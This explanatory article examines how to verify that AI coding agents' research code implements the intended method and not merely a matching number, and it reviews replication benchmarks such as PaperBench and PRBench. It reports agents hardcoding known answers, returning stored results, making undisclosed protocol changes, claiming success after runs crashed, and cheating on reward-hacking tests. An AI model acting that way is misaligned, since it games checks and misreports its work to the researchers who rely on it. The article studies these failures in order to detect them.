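# Checking that AI-written research code implements the intended method

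## Why a matching number does not show that the method was implemented

An AI coding agent is a language model that can use a computer to read files, write programs, run them and try again when something fails. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Researchers now give such agents a published paper or a plan for a new experiment, and the agent writes the code, runs it and reports a result. In machine learning, the result is often a single number, such as a trained model's accuracy on test data. Getting a number close to the one in the paper does not show that the agent implemented the method the paper describes.

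In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave an agent a paper's source text and datasets but withheld the original code. The agent had to reconstruct the method, run the experiments and compare its results with the paper's claims. Over twelve runs on four papers, it matched all 158 claims it had listed. Hans and Bilionis added many checks on the agent's work, partly because an agent working from a plain prompt can count results from a substitute method as a successful replication.

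A *specification* is a written statement of what the method requires, such as the optimizer, the dataset and the number of passes over the data, in clauses that someone can check one at a time against the code or the run. The *headline number* is the main result that a reproduction has to match. An *outcome match* means that the code's headline number falls within a stated tolerance of the expected one. *Mechanism drift* is any departure of the implemented method from the specified one, whether or not the headline number changes. It includes honest bugs and misreadings as well as shortcuts.

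In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) proposes asking where any oracle's authority comes from, meaning what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. Someone who passes a reproduction because the accuracy matches can point to a number in a published table, but not to the specification, which they never consulted.

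### Rerunning, reimplementing, replicating

The problem is most serious when a team writes new code from a paper's description and runs it on the original data. The same name is often used for rerunning the authors' own code and for collecting new data to ask the same scientific question again.

Official definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" conflict. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the computing society ACM, calls a result "reproduced" if an independent group obtains it with the original artifacts, and "replicated" if the group uses its own. Before 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility by the use of the same data and code, and replicability by the use of new data. An agent that rewrites a method from the paper and runs it on the original data has therefore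 replicated the result by ACM's definition, but has done neither by the National Academies'. The plain terms "rerunning", "reimplementing" and "replicating with new data" are safer.

A team that reruns a paper's original code is using the authors' implementation of the method, so any gap between paper and code is the authors' own. An agent that reimplements the paper has to write the method itself. Hans and Bilionis point out that a paper need not include random seeds, preprocessing conventions or the state of the optimizer, so the agent has to fill in many details.

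### Two sets of programs

The argument is easiest to see as a statement about sets. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, treat a paper as a set of constraints $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$ and write $P \models c$ when program $P$ satisfies constraint $c$. Let $r(P)$ be the headline number that $P$ produces, $r^*$ the published one and $\delta$ the tolerance. Then there are two sets to consider, the faithful programs and the matching ones:

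$$F = \{P : P \models c_i \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad M_\delta = \left\{P : \frac{|r(P) - r^*|}{|r^*|} \le \delta\right\}$$

An outcome match shows that $P$ is in $M_\delta$, but not that it is in $F$, because some matching programs are not faithful. A one-line program that prints $r^*$ is in $M_\delta$ for any tolerance, including zero. More realistic examples are programs that train on an undisclosed subset of the data, or that measure an easier experimental condition than the assigned one, as an agent did in *RECLAIM* (2026). In practice, $M_\delta$ is the larger set, because a program has to meet only one condition on one number to be in it, but every clause to be in $F$.

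$F$ is not a subset of $M_\delta$ either. A faithful program can miss the target because of an unlucky random seed or because the published number was wrong, so a mismatch does not prove drift.

A matching number is still some evidence that a program implements the intended method, but its strength depends on how often programs that have drifted from the method would match too. As an illustration, suppose 90 percent of faithful programs would match. If only 10 percent of drifted programs would match, a match multiplies the odds that the program is faithful by nine. If the drift barely affects the number, so that 80 percent of drifted programs would match, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which is very weak evidence. A match is therefore good evidence against drift only when that drift would change the number substantially.

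Software testers use the term coincidental correctness for cases where faulty code produces the right output. A function that identifies leap years, the running example in Mughal and Bilal's review, must exclude years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400. If the programmer forgets the exception for 400, the function still gives the right answer for 1900 but the wrong one for 2000. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) sets out three conditions for a fault to show up in a test: execution must reach the faulty code, the program's internal state must become wrong, and the wrong state must propagate to the output. In research code, the wrong state can very easily fail to affect the output, because so much computation lies between one wrong line and a final accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) cites earlier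 work in which checks on a program's internal state caught faults that checks on its output missed.

Three features of machine learning experiments make $M_\delta$ especially roomy.

A number can match because the tolerance is loose. With a target accuracy of 93 percent, a relative tolerance of 2 percent accepts anything from 91.1 to 94.9 percent. The share of results that match also depends heavily on the matching rule. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) studied agents that reimplemented social-science analyses without the original code. The strongest models reproduced a little over 40 percent of coefficients and standard errors exactly after rounding. When a coefficient only had to fall inside the original 95 percent confidence interval, even the worst agent passed on more than half.

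Two models can also match on the headline number and still behave differently, because that number is a single scalar. Two image classifiers that each score 93 percent on 10,000 test images make 700 errors apiece, and they may share all of those errors or none. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trained sets of models that performed alike on familiar data but behaved differently on data from elsewhere.

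Hans and Bilionis note that data sampling, initialization and implementation choices can change a result even when the description of the algorithm stays fixed. The tolerance for a match must be at least as wide as this variation for faithful programs to pass. A program that departs from the intended method will then also pass if the departure changes the result by less than that variation.

Papers are often too incomplete for us to require exact agreement with their results. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce thirteen astrophysics papers from *Nature* with an agent system. Eleven had at least one issue that prevented a uniquely specified path to the result. *Scientist World* (2026) sensibly instructs its reproducing agent to implement the original paper's actual method, but does not require it to match the exact numbers. This relaxes $M_\delta$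 but requires membership of $F$, which someone still has to check.

### An optimizer that is nearly the right one

If a paper specifies training the network with AdamW and the agent writes Adam with an L2 penalty, the code has drifted slightly from the method.

Adam and AdamW are both optimizers, the part of a training program that adjusts the network's weights after each batch of data. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses the average squared gradient to give each weight its own step size. Practitioners often want to keep weights small, which tends to help a network on new data. They can shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), or they can add a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss, whose gradient pulls the weights towards zero (L2 regularization). *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov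 and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW and showed that weight decay and L2 regularization are not equivalent for Adam.

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\nabla f_t$ for the gradient of the loss on batch $t$, $\alpha$ for the learning rate, $\eta_t$ for a schedule that scales it over time, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. Both versions compute the same averages from a gradient $g_t$, with all operations element by element:

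$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how long the averages remember, and a tiny $\epsilon$ below prevents division by zero. Adam with an L2 penalty puts the decay term into the gradient:

$$g_t = \nabla f_t(\theta_{t-1}) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

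AdamW leaves the gradient alone and applies the decay directly to the weights:

$$g_t = \nabla f_t(\theta_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

The two versions differ only in where $\lambda\theta_{t-1}$ enters the update. In the L2 version, it is divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW shrinks every weight at the same relative rate.

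Tuning the L2 penalty can't make it equivalent to weight decay in Adam. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, an L2 penalty with coefficient $\lambda' = \lambda/\alpha$ gives the same updates as weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no such coefficient exists for an optimizer that rescales the gradient by a matrix $M_t$, unless $M_t$ scales every weight equally. The updates would agree only if $\lambda\theta = \alpha\lambda' M_t\theta$ for every weight vector $\theta$, and Adam doesn't meet this condition because it scales weights differently. The two methods are easy to confuse because popular libraries have often labelled the L2 penalty "weight decay".

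Accuracy often doesn't reveal whether code used Adam or AdamW. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness*, compared the two on standard image classification tasks. With batch normalization, a common layer that standardizes the signals inside a network, the tuned optimizers performed on par. The best decay strength was zero in every case, and with $\lambda = 0$ the two update rules are identical. On a benchmark of product reviews, *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports accuracies over three seeds of 72.02 percent for Adam and 72.27 percent for AdamW, a difference close to the spread of 0.21 for AdamW alone.

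A real improvement can be smaller than the tolerance for calling two results a match. Loshchilov and Hutter report that AdamW improves test error by 15 percent in relative terms over Adam with L2 regularization. On a model with 4 percent error, that is 0.6 of a percentage point, or 96.6 percent accuracy instead of 96.0. Most people would call that a match. Running the two update rules for a few steps on the same fixed inputs will show the difference.

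### When a different route is good enough

For a lot of work, if the accuracy is the same, it doesn't matter which optimizer produced it. Someone who needs a working classifier, or a faster routine for a known calculation, wants the output and doesn't care how it was produced.

In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) gave Claude Code published papers from eleven fields and asked it to reproduce a baseline from each and then beat it, in at most twenty attempts. Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven, each within a working day. In the graph machine learning case, it replaced the paper's method and took 38 attempts, exceeding the limit. In computational physics, it found that the original code was solving a harder problem than necessary, and by its own account its shortcut gave the same outputs on every tested case in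 less time. Neither change should be criticised as "drift", because the task was to beat the baseline, not to preserve the method.

This view holds only if the outcome is the one that matters and is measured properly on the inputs that matter, and one headline number seldom meets those conditions. Suwannik's network security result came from 50 benchmark networks, where the paper had used 200, and from a simplified simulator in place of a proprietary one.

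How the code produced a number matters when the conclusion is about the method. Loshchilov and Hutter claim that decoupling weight decay from the gradient update improves Adam. Suppose an agent sets out to test this but implements the L2 version in both arms of the comparison. It will find no difference because both arms run the same algorithm, and a reader may conclude that a true result failed to replicate. Ablations, which remove one component to measure its contribution, fail in the same way if that component was never implemented.

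The difference between AdamW and Adam with L2 regularization also matters when someone will use the code in a new setting. Zhuang and colleagues found that without batch normalization, AdamW clearly beat the L2 version even when both were finely tuned, and the gap grew as the networks got deeper. An agent's code that used the L2 version could therefore match the paper's result on the original network and do worse on another. The best decay strength also depends more on the learning rate in the L2 version, so a colleague who changes one may leave the other badly tuned without realizing it.

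A matching number produced the wrong way probably does the most damage in safety tests. For example, a model might refuse 98 percent of harmful requests in the original evaluation, and a reimplementation might also report 98 percent, but only because most requests failed to load and the script counted empty replies as refusals. The numbers would match even though the reimplementation had barely tested the model. Besides the presence of the method, Yu and colleagues ask that the data, training and baselines stay relevant to the original experiment, that the design actually test the claim, and that the results be valid evidence for or against it. A script can finish without error and print plausible metrics while meeting none of these requirements.

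### How researchers check such code now

The best recent evidence on everyday practice comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), a survey conducted in July and August 2025 of researchers who write code. Nearly all of them were in the United States, and most were at universities. Respondents described one task for which they had used an AI tool, then answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" O'Brien and colleagues could categorize 506 of the 527 written answers, and one answer could mention several checks.

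| Check that respondents described | Share of 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used unit tests or another test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review | 2.0% |

Most of these checks test the program's output. Reading the code is the most common way to check the method, but about four in five accounts don't mention it. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with which checks they reported, but it was higher among those more confident in the tool.

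These figures are lower bounds because they count only what people chose to write down about a single episode. O'Brien and colleagues coded "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a test suite, which lowers the 2.8 percent figure. When asked about their work in general, 28.7 percent of the same respondents said they regularly used unit tests. Many of the tasks were also small, and looking at a plot is a good way to check a plot. The survey also mostly predates the use of agents, with 61.7 percent of respondents naming ChatGPT as their main tool and 1.4 percent naming Claude Code.

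Suwannik's study does involve an agent, and its code was checked even less. Suwannik did not audit the code line by line in any of the eleven experiments, accepted the reported results without running the programs outside the Claude Code session, and calls the results preliminary for that reason. The agent misidentified dataset files and used a synthetic dataset, but returned plausible-looking results with no sign that anything needed checking.

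## How AI-written code reaches the right result by the wrong route

Suwannik's agent used a synthetic dataset without drawing attention to it. Agents also depart from the specification when they replace the method, cut the training, skip a pretrained model, or stop before they have run every comparison.

### Kinds of drift

An agent can replace the intended method with something that already contains the answer. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight agents, each a language model paired with the software that runs it. One task was to learn from examples how to solve a family of differential equations, and the score was the error on new inputs. For one equation, the task's README file gave the exact solution, $u(x) = \sin(\pi x)$. One agent's submission computed $\sin(\pi x)$ at the test points for that equation. It fitted no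 model, never read the training data, and had almost no error.

Another agent had to search for the pattern of quantum operations that gives an error-correcting code its lowest error rate. It wrote a real parallel search, but the program ran it only if someone set an environment variable, which the grader never did. By default, the program returned a stored answer, probably from an earlier session. A reviewer could read the search function and find nothing wrong with it, because the fault is in the code that decides whether to run it.

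Cuts to the data or the training are less obvious. Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions of well-known machine learning papers with ABE-Ralph, a system they built to guide an agent through a reproduction and check its work. One paper introduced ColBERT, a text-search model that learns partly from hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant to a query but aren't. The agent left out the step that finds them, and the trained model failed to separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Code that omits such a step doesn't implement the method, even if its network and loss function are correct.

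An agent may also skip a pretrained checkpoint, the saved weights of a model already trained on a large dataset. PEGASUS is a summarization model whose main contribution is its pretraining. When the checkpoint failed to download, the agent started from random weights and trained for three epochs on 50,000 samples. The resulting model scored 32 percent below BERT and 55 percent below BART, two other pretrained language models. A numerical check would catch this error, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that PEGASUS doesn't work.

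Some methods have an advantage only at large scale, so a small reproduction can reverse the paper's conclusion. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, depends on pretraining with a lot of data. The agent trained it from scratch on a small dataset, where it lost 20 percentage points of accuracy and fell behind conventional networks. In another run, a shallower version of U-Net, a network for segmenting medical images, beat the full version when there was little training data. Even when every line of code in such a run is correct, the result is not evidence about the method at its original scale.

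Finally, an agent can skip some of the specified configurations. An agent testing DDIM, a faster way of sampling from an image generator than the older DDPM, finished 4 of 12 planned conditions with a single random seed. It never ran DDPM, so it had no baseline for measuring a speedup. In a reproduction of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, all nine runs on continuous control tasks crashed. The agent still reported success at continuous control, based on a simple pole-balancing task with discrete actions.

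### What the ABE-Ralph study measured

ABE-Ralph starts from a written contract that lists the datasets, components, baselines and metrics a reproduction needs. It then takes the agent through eight steps, from finding the data to writing a report, and applies three checks. In the semantic check, a language model judges whether the report supports the paper's claims. The structural check parses the code and looks for the required components. The numerical check, as Yu and colleagues define it, requires an outcome match and also requires the method to beat its baseline if it did so in the paper.

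The 30 runs covered 12 areas of machine learning. The code executed in 93 percent of them, which is the usual standard for success, but only 13 runs (43.3 percent) had none of the problems that Yu and colleagues looked for.

| Problem | Runs affected | Share of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | 53.3% |
| Undisclosed change to the protocol | 6 | 20.0% |
| Core method missing or replaced | 5 | 16.7% |
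| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | 13.3% |
| Results saved under unexpected names | 2 | 6.7% |

These rates come from agents that had a specification and a system meant to hold them to it, so they don't measure how often an unsupervised agent would drift from the intended method. Yu and colleagues also gave the same specifications to Claude Code without ABE-Ralph's feedback. Claude Code scored 78 out of 100 for alignment with the paper, against 90 for ABE-Ralph, and often bypassed network layers or lowered the image resolution just to get the program to finish.

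The total of 17 is too high an estimate of how many runs departed from the method. The only problems in five of those runs were misnamed results or missing experiments. Writing "acc" instead of "accuracy" in a results file, for example, can cause parsing errors, but it isn't mechanism drift. The other 12 runs, or 40 percent of all runs, had a changed protocol, a missing method or a reversed conclusion.

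The individual labels are also unreliable. ABE-Ralph assigns them by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" or "upper bound", so it could flag a faithful reproduction of a method that trains from scratch and miss a shortcut that nobody wrote down. Of the five runs labeled as having a missing or replaced method, two received the label because the agent never ran a baseline, and one because training was unstable.

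Yu and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of their main example of a replaced method. The example is a reproduction of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using documents it looks up. In the main account, the text generator failed to compile and the agent substituted exact-match string lookups, which matched the expected metrics. In the run-by-run notes, the generator worked but relied on what it had memorized when retrieval failed, getting 1.8 percent of those answers exactly right, compared with 42.1 percent when retrieval succeeded.

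To see which check mattered most, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version of ABE-Ralph | Average score | Instructions removed from the agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 44.2 | None |
| Without the numerical check | 43.5 (−0.7) | Compare results with the target metrics |
| Without the structural check | 42.6 (−1.6) | Search for reference code and follow it |
| Without the semantic check | 38.7 (−5.5) | Audit the work in depth and look for root causes |

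They conclude that the semantic check is the most important and that comparing numbers is a weak safeguard. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The ablation removed instructions from the prompt, so the 5.5 points measure the value of telling an agent to audit its own work, not the value of an independent check. The numerical check in the code only confirms that the results file has entries for the expected datasets and method, and never compares values with the paper's. The score is the framework's own mix of design, reliability, rigor and completeness, and it excludes the framework's separate score for alignment with the paper.

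Fei and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 800 runs. In 72.1 percent of them, the code diverged from the method that the agent described in its own report. An AI judge assigned these labels after reading each run's code, logs and data. It agreed well overall with human experts on the 50 runs they also labelled (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Fei and colleagues don't report the judge's error rate for each type of failure, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower than 72.1 percent.

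### Good predictions from the wrong law

Separating the result from the method is easier when the experimenter knows the true mechanism exactly. For this purpose, Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built simulated physical worlds, some following a textbook law and others an altered version of it. The agent, running in Claude Code, received a table of observations and had to report the law behind them. Chauhan then ran the reported law forward, and it passed the prediction test if its normalized error was at most 0.10 on both the rest of the observed trajectory and a new one with different starting conditions. A separate test compared the reported law with the true one.

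In the altered drag world, the force on an object with velocity $\mathbf{v}$ is $-k\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^{p-1}\mathbf{v}$, with $p = 1.6$ instead of the textbook $p = 1$. All five runs passed the prediction test, but only one recovered the exponent. In another run, the agent fitted an exponent of about 1.54 but reported linear drag because it was simpler. The linear law passed with errors of 0.023 and 0.084.

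The wrong law can pass because drag brings everything to rest. For an object of unit mass with no other force on it, speed $s$ follows one of these two curves:

$$p=1:\; s(t) = s_0 e^{-kt} \qquad\qquad p=1.6:\; s(t) = \left(s_0^{-0.6} + 0.6\,kt\right)^{-1/0.6}$$

Both curves fall steadily towards zero, and they can stay close for a long time if $k$ is fitted separately for each. New starting conditions help only if they include speeds at which the curves diverge.

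The altered gravity world gave the opposite result. Four of five runs recovered an exponent near the true 2.3, rather than Newton's 2. In one run, the agent ruled out Newton's law after noticing that the orbit's closest point shifted with each turn. But only one run passed the prediction test. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the coefficients probably built up over many orbits and spoiled the predictions. A tolerance on the final number would reject these runs even though they had the right mechanism.

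Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, and 22 of them received grades. Only two of the graded runs were textbook worlds, so there is no real comparison group, and every run used the same type of agent. Among the 20 answers that the grading program could parse, six predicted well with the wrong law, three had the right law but predicted badly, four passed both tests and seven failed both. These results show that both kinds of mismatch occur, but not how common they are. Reproducing a paper is also easier in one respect, because the paper describes the method and the agent doesn't have to infer it.

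### Why agents drift

Many reproductions run on much less hardware than the original. Yu and colleagues' sample contract for DPR, a search model, allows 18 hours on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. If the program runs out of memory, an agent might shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, which changes the experiment. ABE-Ralph instead lets the agent split each batch into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before updating the weights. If the loss is a simple average over examples, this gives the same update as the full batch.

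However, DPR's training loss compares each example with the others in its batch, so splitting the batch into smaller pieces reduces the number of comparisons and changes the loss. Even an approved workaround can therefore be drift for some methods. It is unclear how much drift tight budgets cause overall. Fei and colleagues ran every agent under fixed time and token limits but did not report how failures varied with the remaining budget.

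Broken dependencies cause similar trouble. The PEGASUS download failed, the continuous control environments crashed, and problems building a search index left the RAG run without results on two datasets. A researcher could ask a colleague for help or postpone the experiment, but an agent working alone and told to produce a report is under strong pressure to use whatever will run.

Papers also leave out details that matter, and human researchers have had trouble with this too. PPO and its predecessor TRPO both train a policy, the rule by which a program chooses its actions, and both try to keep each update small. Let $\rho$ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and $A$ an estimate of how much better that action is than average. TRPO maximizes the average of $\rho A$, subject to a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. PPO drops the limit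 and maximizes the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where clipping holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so that the policy gains nothing by pushing it further.

PPO tends to earn higher rewards than TRPO, mostly because of implementation details rather than clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found this in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* by training both algorithms with and without a set of extras from a standard PPO implementation, such as reward scaling and a learning rate that decays over time. These extras appeared only in code or as minor details in papers. An agent that implements PPO from its equations alone could therefore follow the published method and fail to reproduce the published rewards. One that copies the standard code would probably reproduce them,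 but largely because of extras that the equations leave out.

Rewarding the final number also encourages drift. The agent that copied the README solution and the one that returned a stored answer both had an explicit score to improve. Removing the score doesn't solve the problem, though. Seventy of Fei and colleagues' 100 tasks had no such target, and agents still took shortcuts, such as validating a method on data where it could not fail.

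Training can also encourage shortcuts, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, even when it reaches them in ways the scorer can't detect. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from cybersecurity tests that training techniques substantially shape how a model cheats, and that capability alone doesn't fully explain it.

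### Error, shortcut or cheating

An honest error is a departure from the intended method that the agent shows no sign of having noticed. In a reproduction of GraphSAGE, a method for learning from graphs, the agent confused the setting where the model must handle new nodes with the one where it has already seen every node. An undisclosed shortcut is a change that the agent makes to get past an obstacle and then leaves out of its report. In one case, the agent claimed success at continuous control after every such run had crashed. Deliberate cheating is getting a passing result in a way the task forbids, such as tampering with the scorer.

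It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. The agent that returned a stored answer for the quantum task stated in the program's documentation exactly what it was doing, and the one that used the README solution explained its reasoning openly. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat in its tests, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half of the time. They often described the actions as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding. An agent's intent is usually harder to establish than whether the instructions prohibited an action and whether the report disclosed it.

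The distinction affects how strongly a matching number suggests that the code is faithful. An honest error isn't tuned to reproduce the target, so its result will often miss. Suppose, as before, that 90 percent of faithful programs would match and 10 percent of drifted ones would, so that a match multiplies the odds of faithfulness by nine. Now suppose the agent tries ten variants of a drifted program and reports any that matches. If each has an independent 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one match is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. A match then multiplies the odds by at most about 1.5. An agent that keeps adjusting its code until the number matches can therefore destroy most of the evidence in that number without intending to deceive.

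An agent can also run a real experiment whose result means little. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. It used real data, split the data correctly by date, and found that the simple model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8 percent of the variance, when the agent itself noted that over 60 percent was typical. In its self-review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", then opened the abstract with the 22.4 percent figure anyway. Fei and colleagues found that agents identified a serious flaw but left their conclusion unchanged in 82.5 percent of runs.

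Rates of outright cheating vary widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it. The test measures how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

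Frequent cheating by AI agents is therefore avoidable. But these scenarios are ordinary computer tasks, not paper reproductions. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using. A model that rarely does such things may still misread a paper or train on too little data.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also found little sign of cheating. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. After reviewing the raw model calls and all the committed code, they found no case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more attractive conclusion. Instead, the agents tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them when experiments failed. Subagents invented or misreported a result five times,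 and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

This is encouraging, but it comes from five runs on two papers, and the agents were answering open questions rather than trying to match published numbers. The definition of reward hacking was also narrow, and some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result came close to reward hacking. The same agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and ignored explicit rules about exploration time and paper length. None of that is cheating, but an agent that loses track of a page limit over several days could also lose track of a clause in the specification.

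## What paper-replication benchmarks measure

A paper-replication benchmark is a set of published papers with a fixed way of scoring agents that try to reproduce them. If the score depends only on matching a paper's main result, a program can score well by getting the right number with the wrong method, as with any check that only compares outcomes. Recent benchmarks also grade the code or the record of the run, but such a program can still do well on some of them.

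*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has agents replicate machine learning papers from scratch. *RECLAIM*, from the University of Illinois, gives agents whatever a paper's authors released. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses physics papers, and *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers fields from antenna design to robotics. All four use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the work against written criteria.

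| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What it does not see | What the judge grades | Right number, wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | The paper and clarifications from its authors | The grading criteria and the authors' code | Code, execution and results, item by item | Loses some code items, keeps the result items |
| PRBench | The paper and task instructions | Reference code, reference data and grading criteria | Understanding, code, data and completeness | Can score 70 percent |
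| RECLAIM | The paper, released material and the target number | The exact settings behind the target | The number and how the run produced it | Partial credit or zero, if the judge notices |
| PaperBenchX | The paper, a task specification and scientific software | A reference solution, grading criteria and tolerances | The outputs of a fresh run | Loses the items on how the model was built, if the judge notices |

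### PaperBench

PaperBench contains 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected for special presentation in 2024. An AI agent replicating a paper may browse the web but not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, found ten violations in 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero.

The agent submits a code repository with a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, so they can tell new results from any the agent saved earlier. An LLM judge then grades the submission against a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The top of the tree covers the whole paper, and each branch breaks a contribution down into parts small enough that an expert could check each in less than 15 minutes. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one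 of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper.

The branches end in 8,316 pass-or-fail items of three types. The counts below are totals across the 20 papers. The last column gives the judge's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge passes items that should fail or fails items that should pass.

| Item type | What the judge decides | Items | Does the judge see the source code? | Judge's F1 |
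|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Whether the code appears to implement a requirement correctly | 3,674 | Yes | 0.72 |
| Execution | Whether the script actually carried out a step | 4,076 | Yes | 0.82 |
| Result match | Whether the new outputs agree with a result in the paper | 566 | No | 0.94 |

The judge's overall F1 is 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. But it is least accurate on the code items, which are the most likely to reveal mechanism drift. It is most accurate on the result items, which it grades without seeing the source code. The judge was tested on attempts to replicate only five papers, and none of those attempts was designed to fool it.

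Each item and branch has a weight for its importance relative to its siblings. The score of a branch $v$ is the weighted average of the scores of the parts $u$ directly below it:

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_u w_u\,S(u)}{\sum_u w_u}$$

An item scores 0 or 1, and repeating the calculation up the tree gives the score for the whole paper.

A single wrong step in the method can therefore lower the score very little. Suppose a branch for one experiment has four items: implement AdamW (weight 1), build the network and load the data (weight 1), complete the training run (weight 1), and match the accuracy (weight 2). A program that uses Adam with an L2 penalty fails the first item but can still pass the rest and score 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. If the paper has five such branches with equal weights, the wrong optimizer in this one lowers the total by four percentage points. If the judge doesn't notice the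 wrong optimizer, the total doesn't drop at all.

Starace and colleagues include the code and execution items mainly to give partial credit. They overstate the case when they argue that a rubric could consist of result items alone, since matching the results replicates the paper "by definition". Whether results can stand in for the method depends on how many there are and how sensitive they are to the method. The rubrics range from 4 result items for one paper to 71 for another, and it would be much easier for an unfaithful program to match 4. Some result items also require more than matching a headline number. One requires that removing a particular component lowers the score in every setup tested, which is hard to satisfy if the program never included the component.

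Grading code without running it can't fully establish that the code is correct. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4 percent on a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code items, and 24.4 percent on the full benchmark with the same setup. Its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48).

PaperBench's launch scores are now out of date. In the standard setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6 percent. The agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, so few of these submissions can have included full-scale experiments.

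### PRBench

PRBench has 30 tasks from published physics papers. Experts at Peking University first reproduced every paper, which gave them reference code and data to grade against. The agent works in an isolated container, and the judge gets the reference material only after the agent finishes.

The overall score combines four grades:

$$S = 0.6\,d + 0.3\,p + 0.05\,(a + f)$$

The data grade $d$ measures how closely the outputs match the reference data, and the program grade $p$ measures whether the code implements the method faithfully. The analysis grade $a$ depends on whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and the files grade $f$ depends on whether it produced everything the task required.

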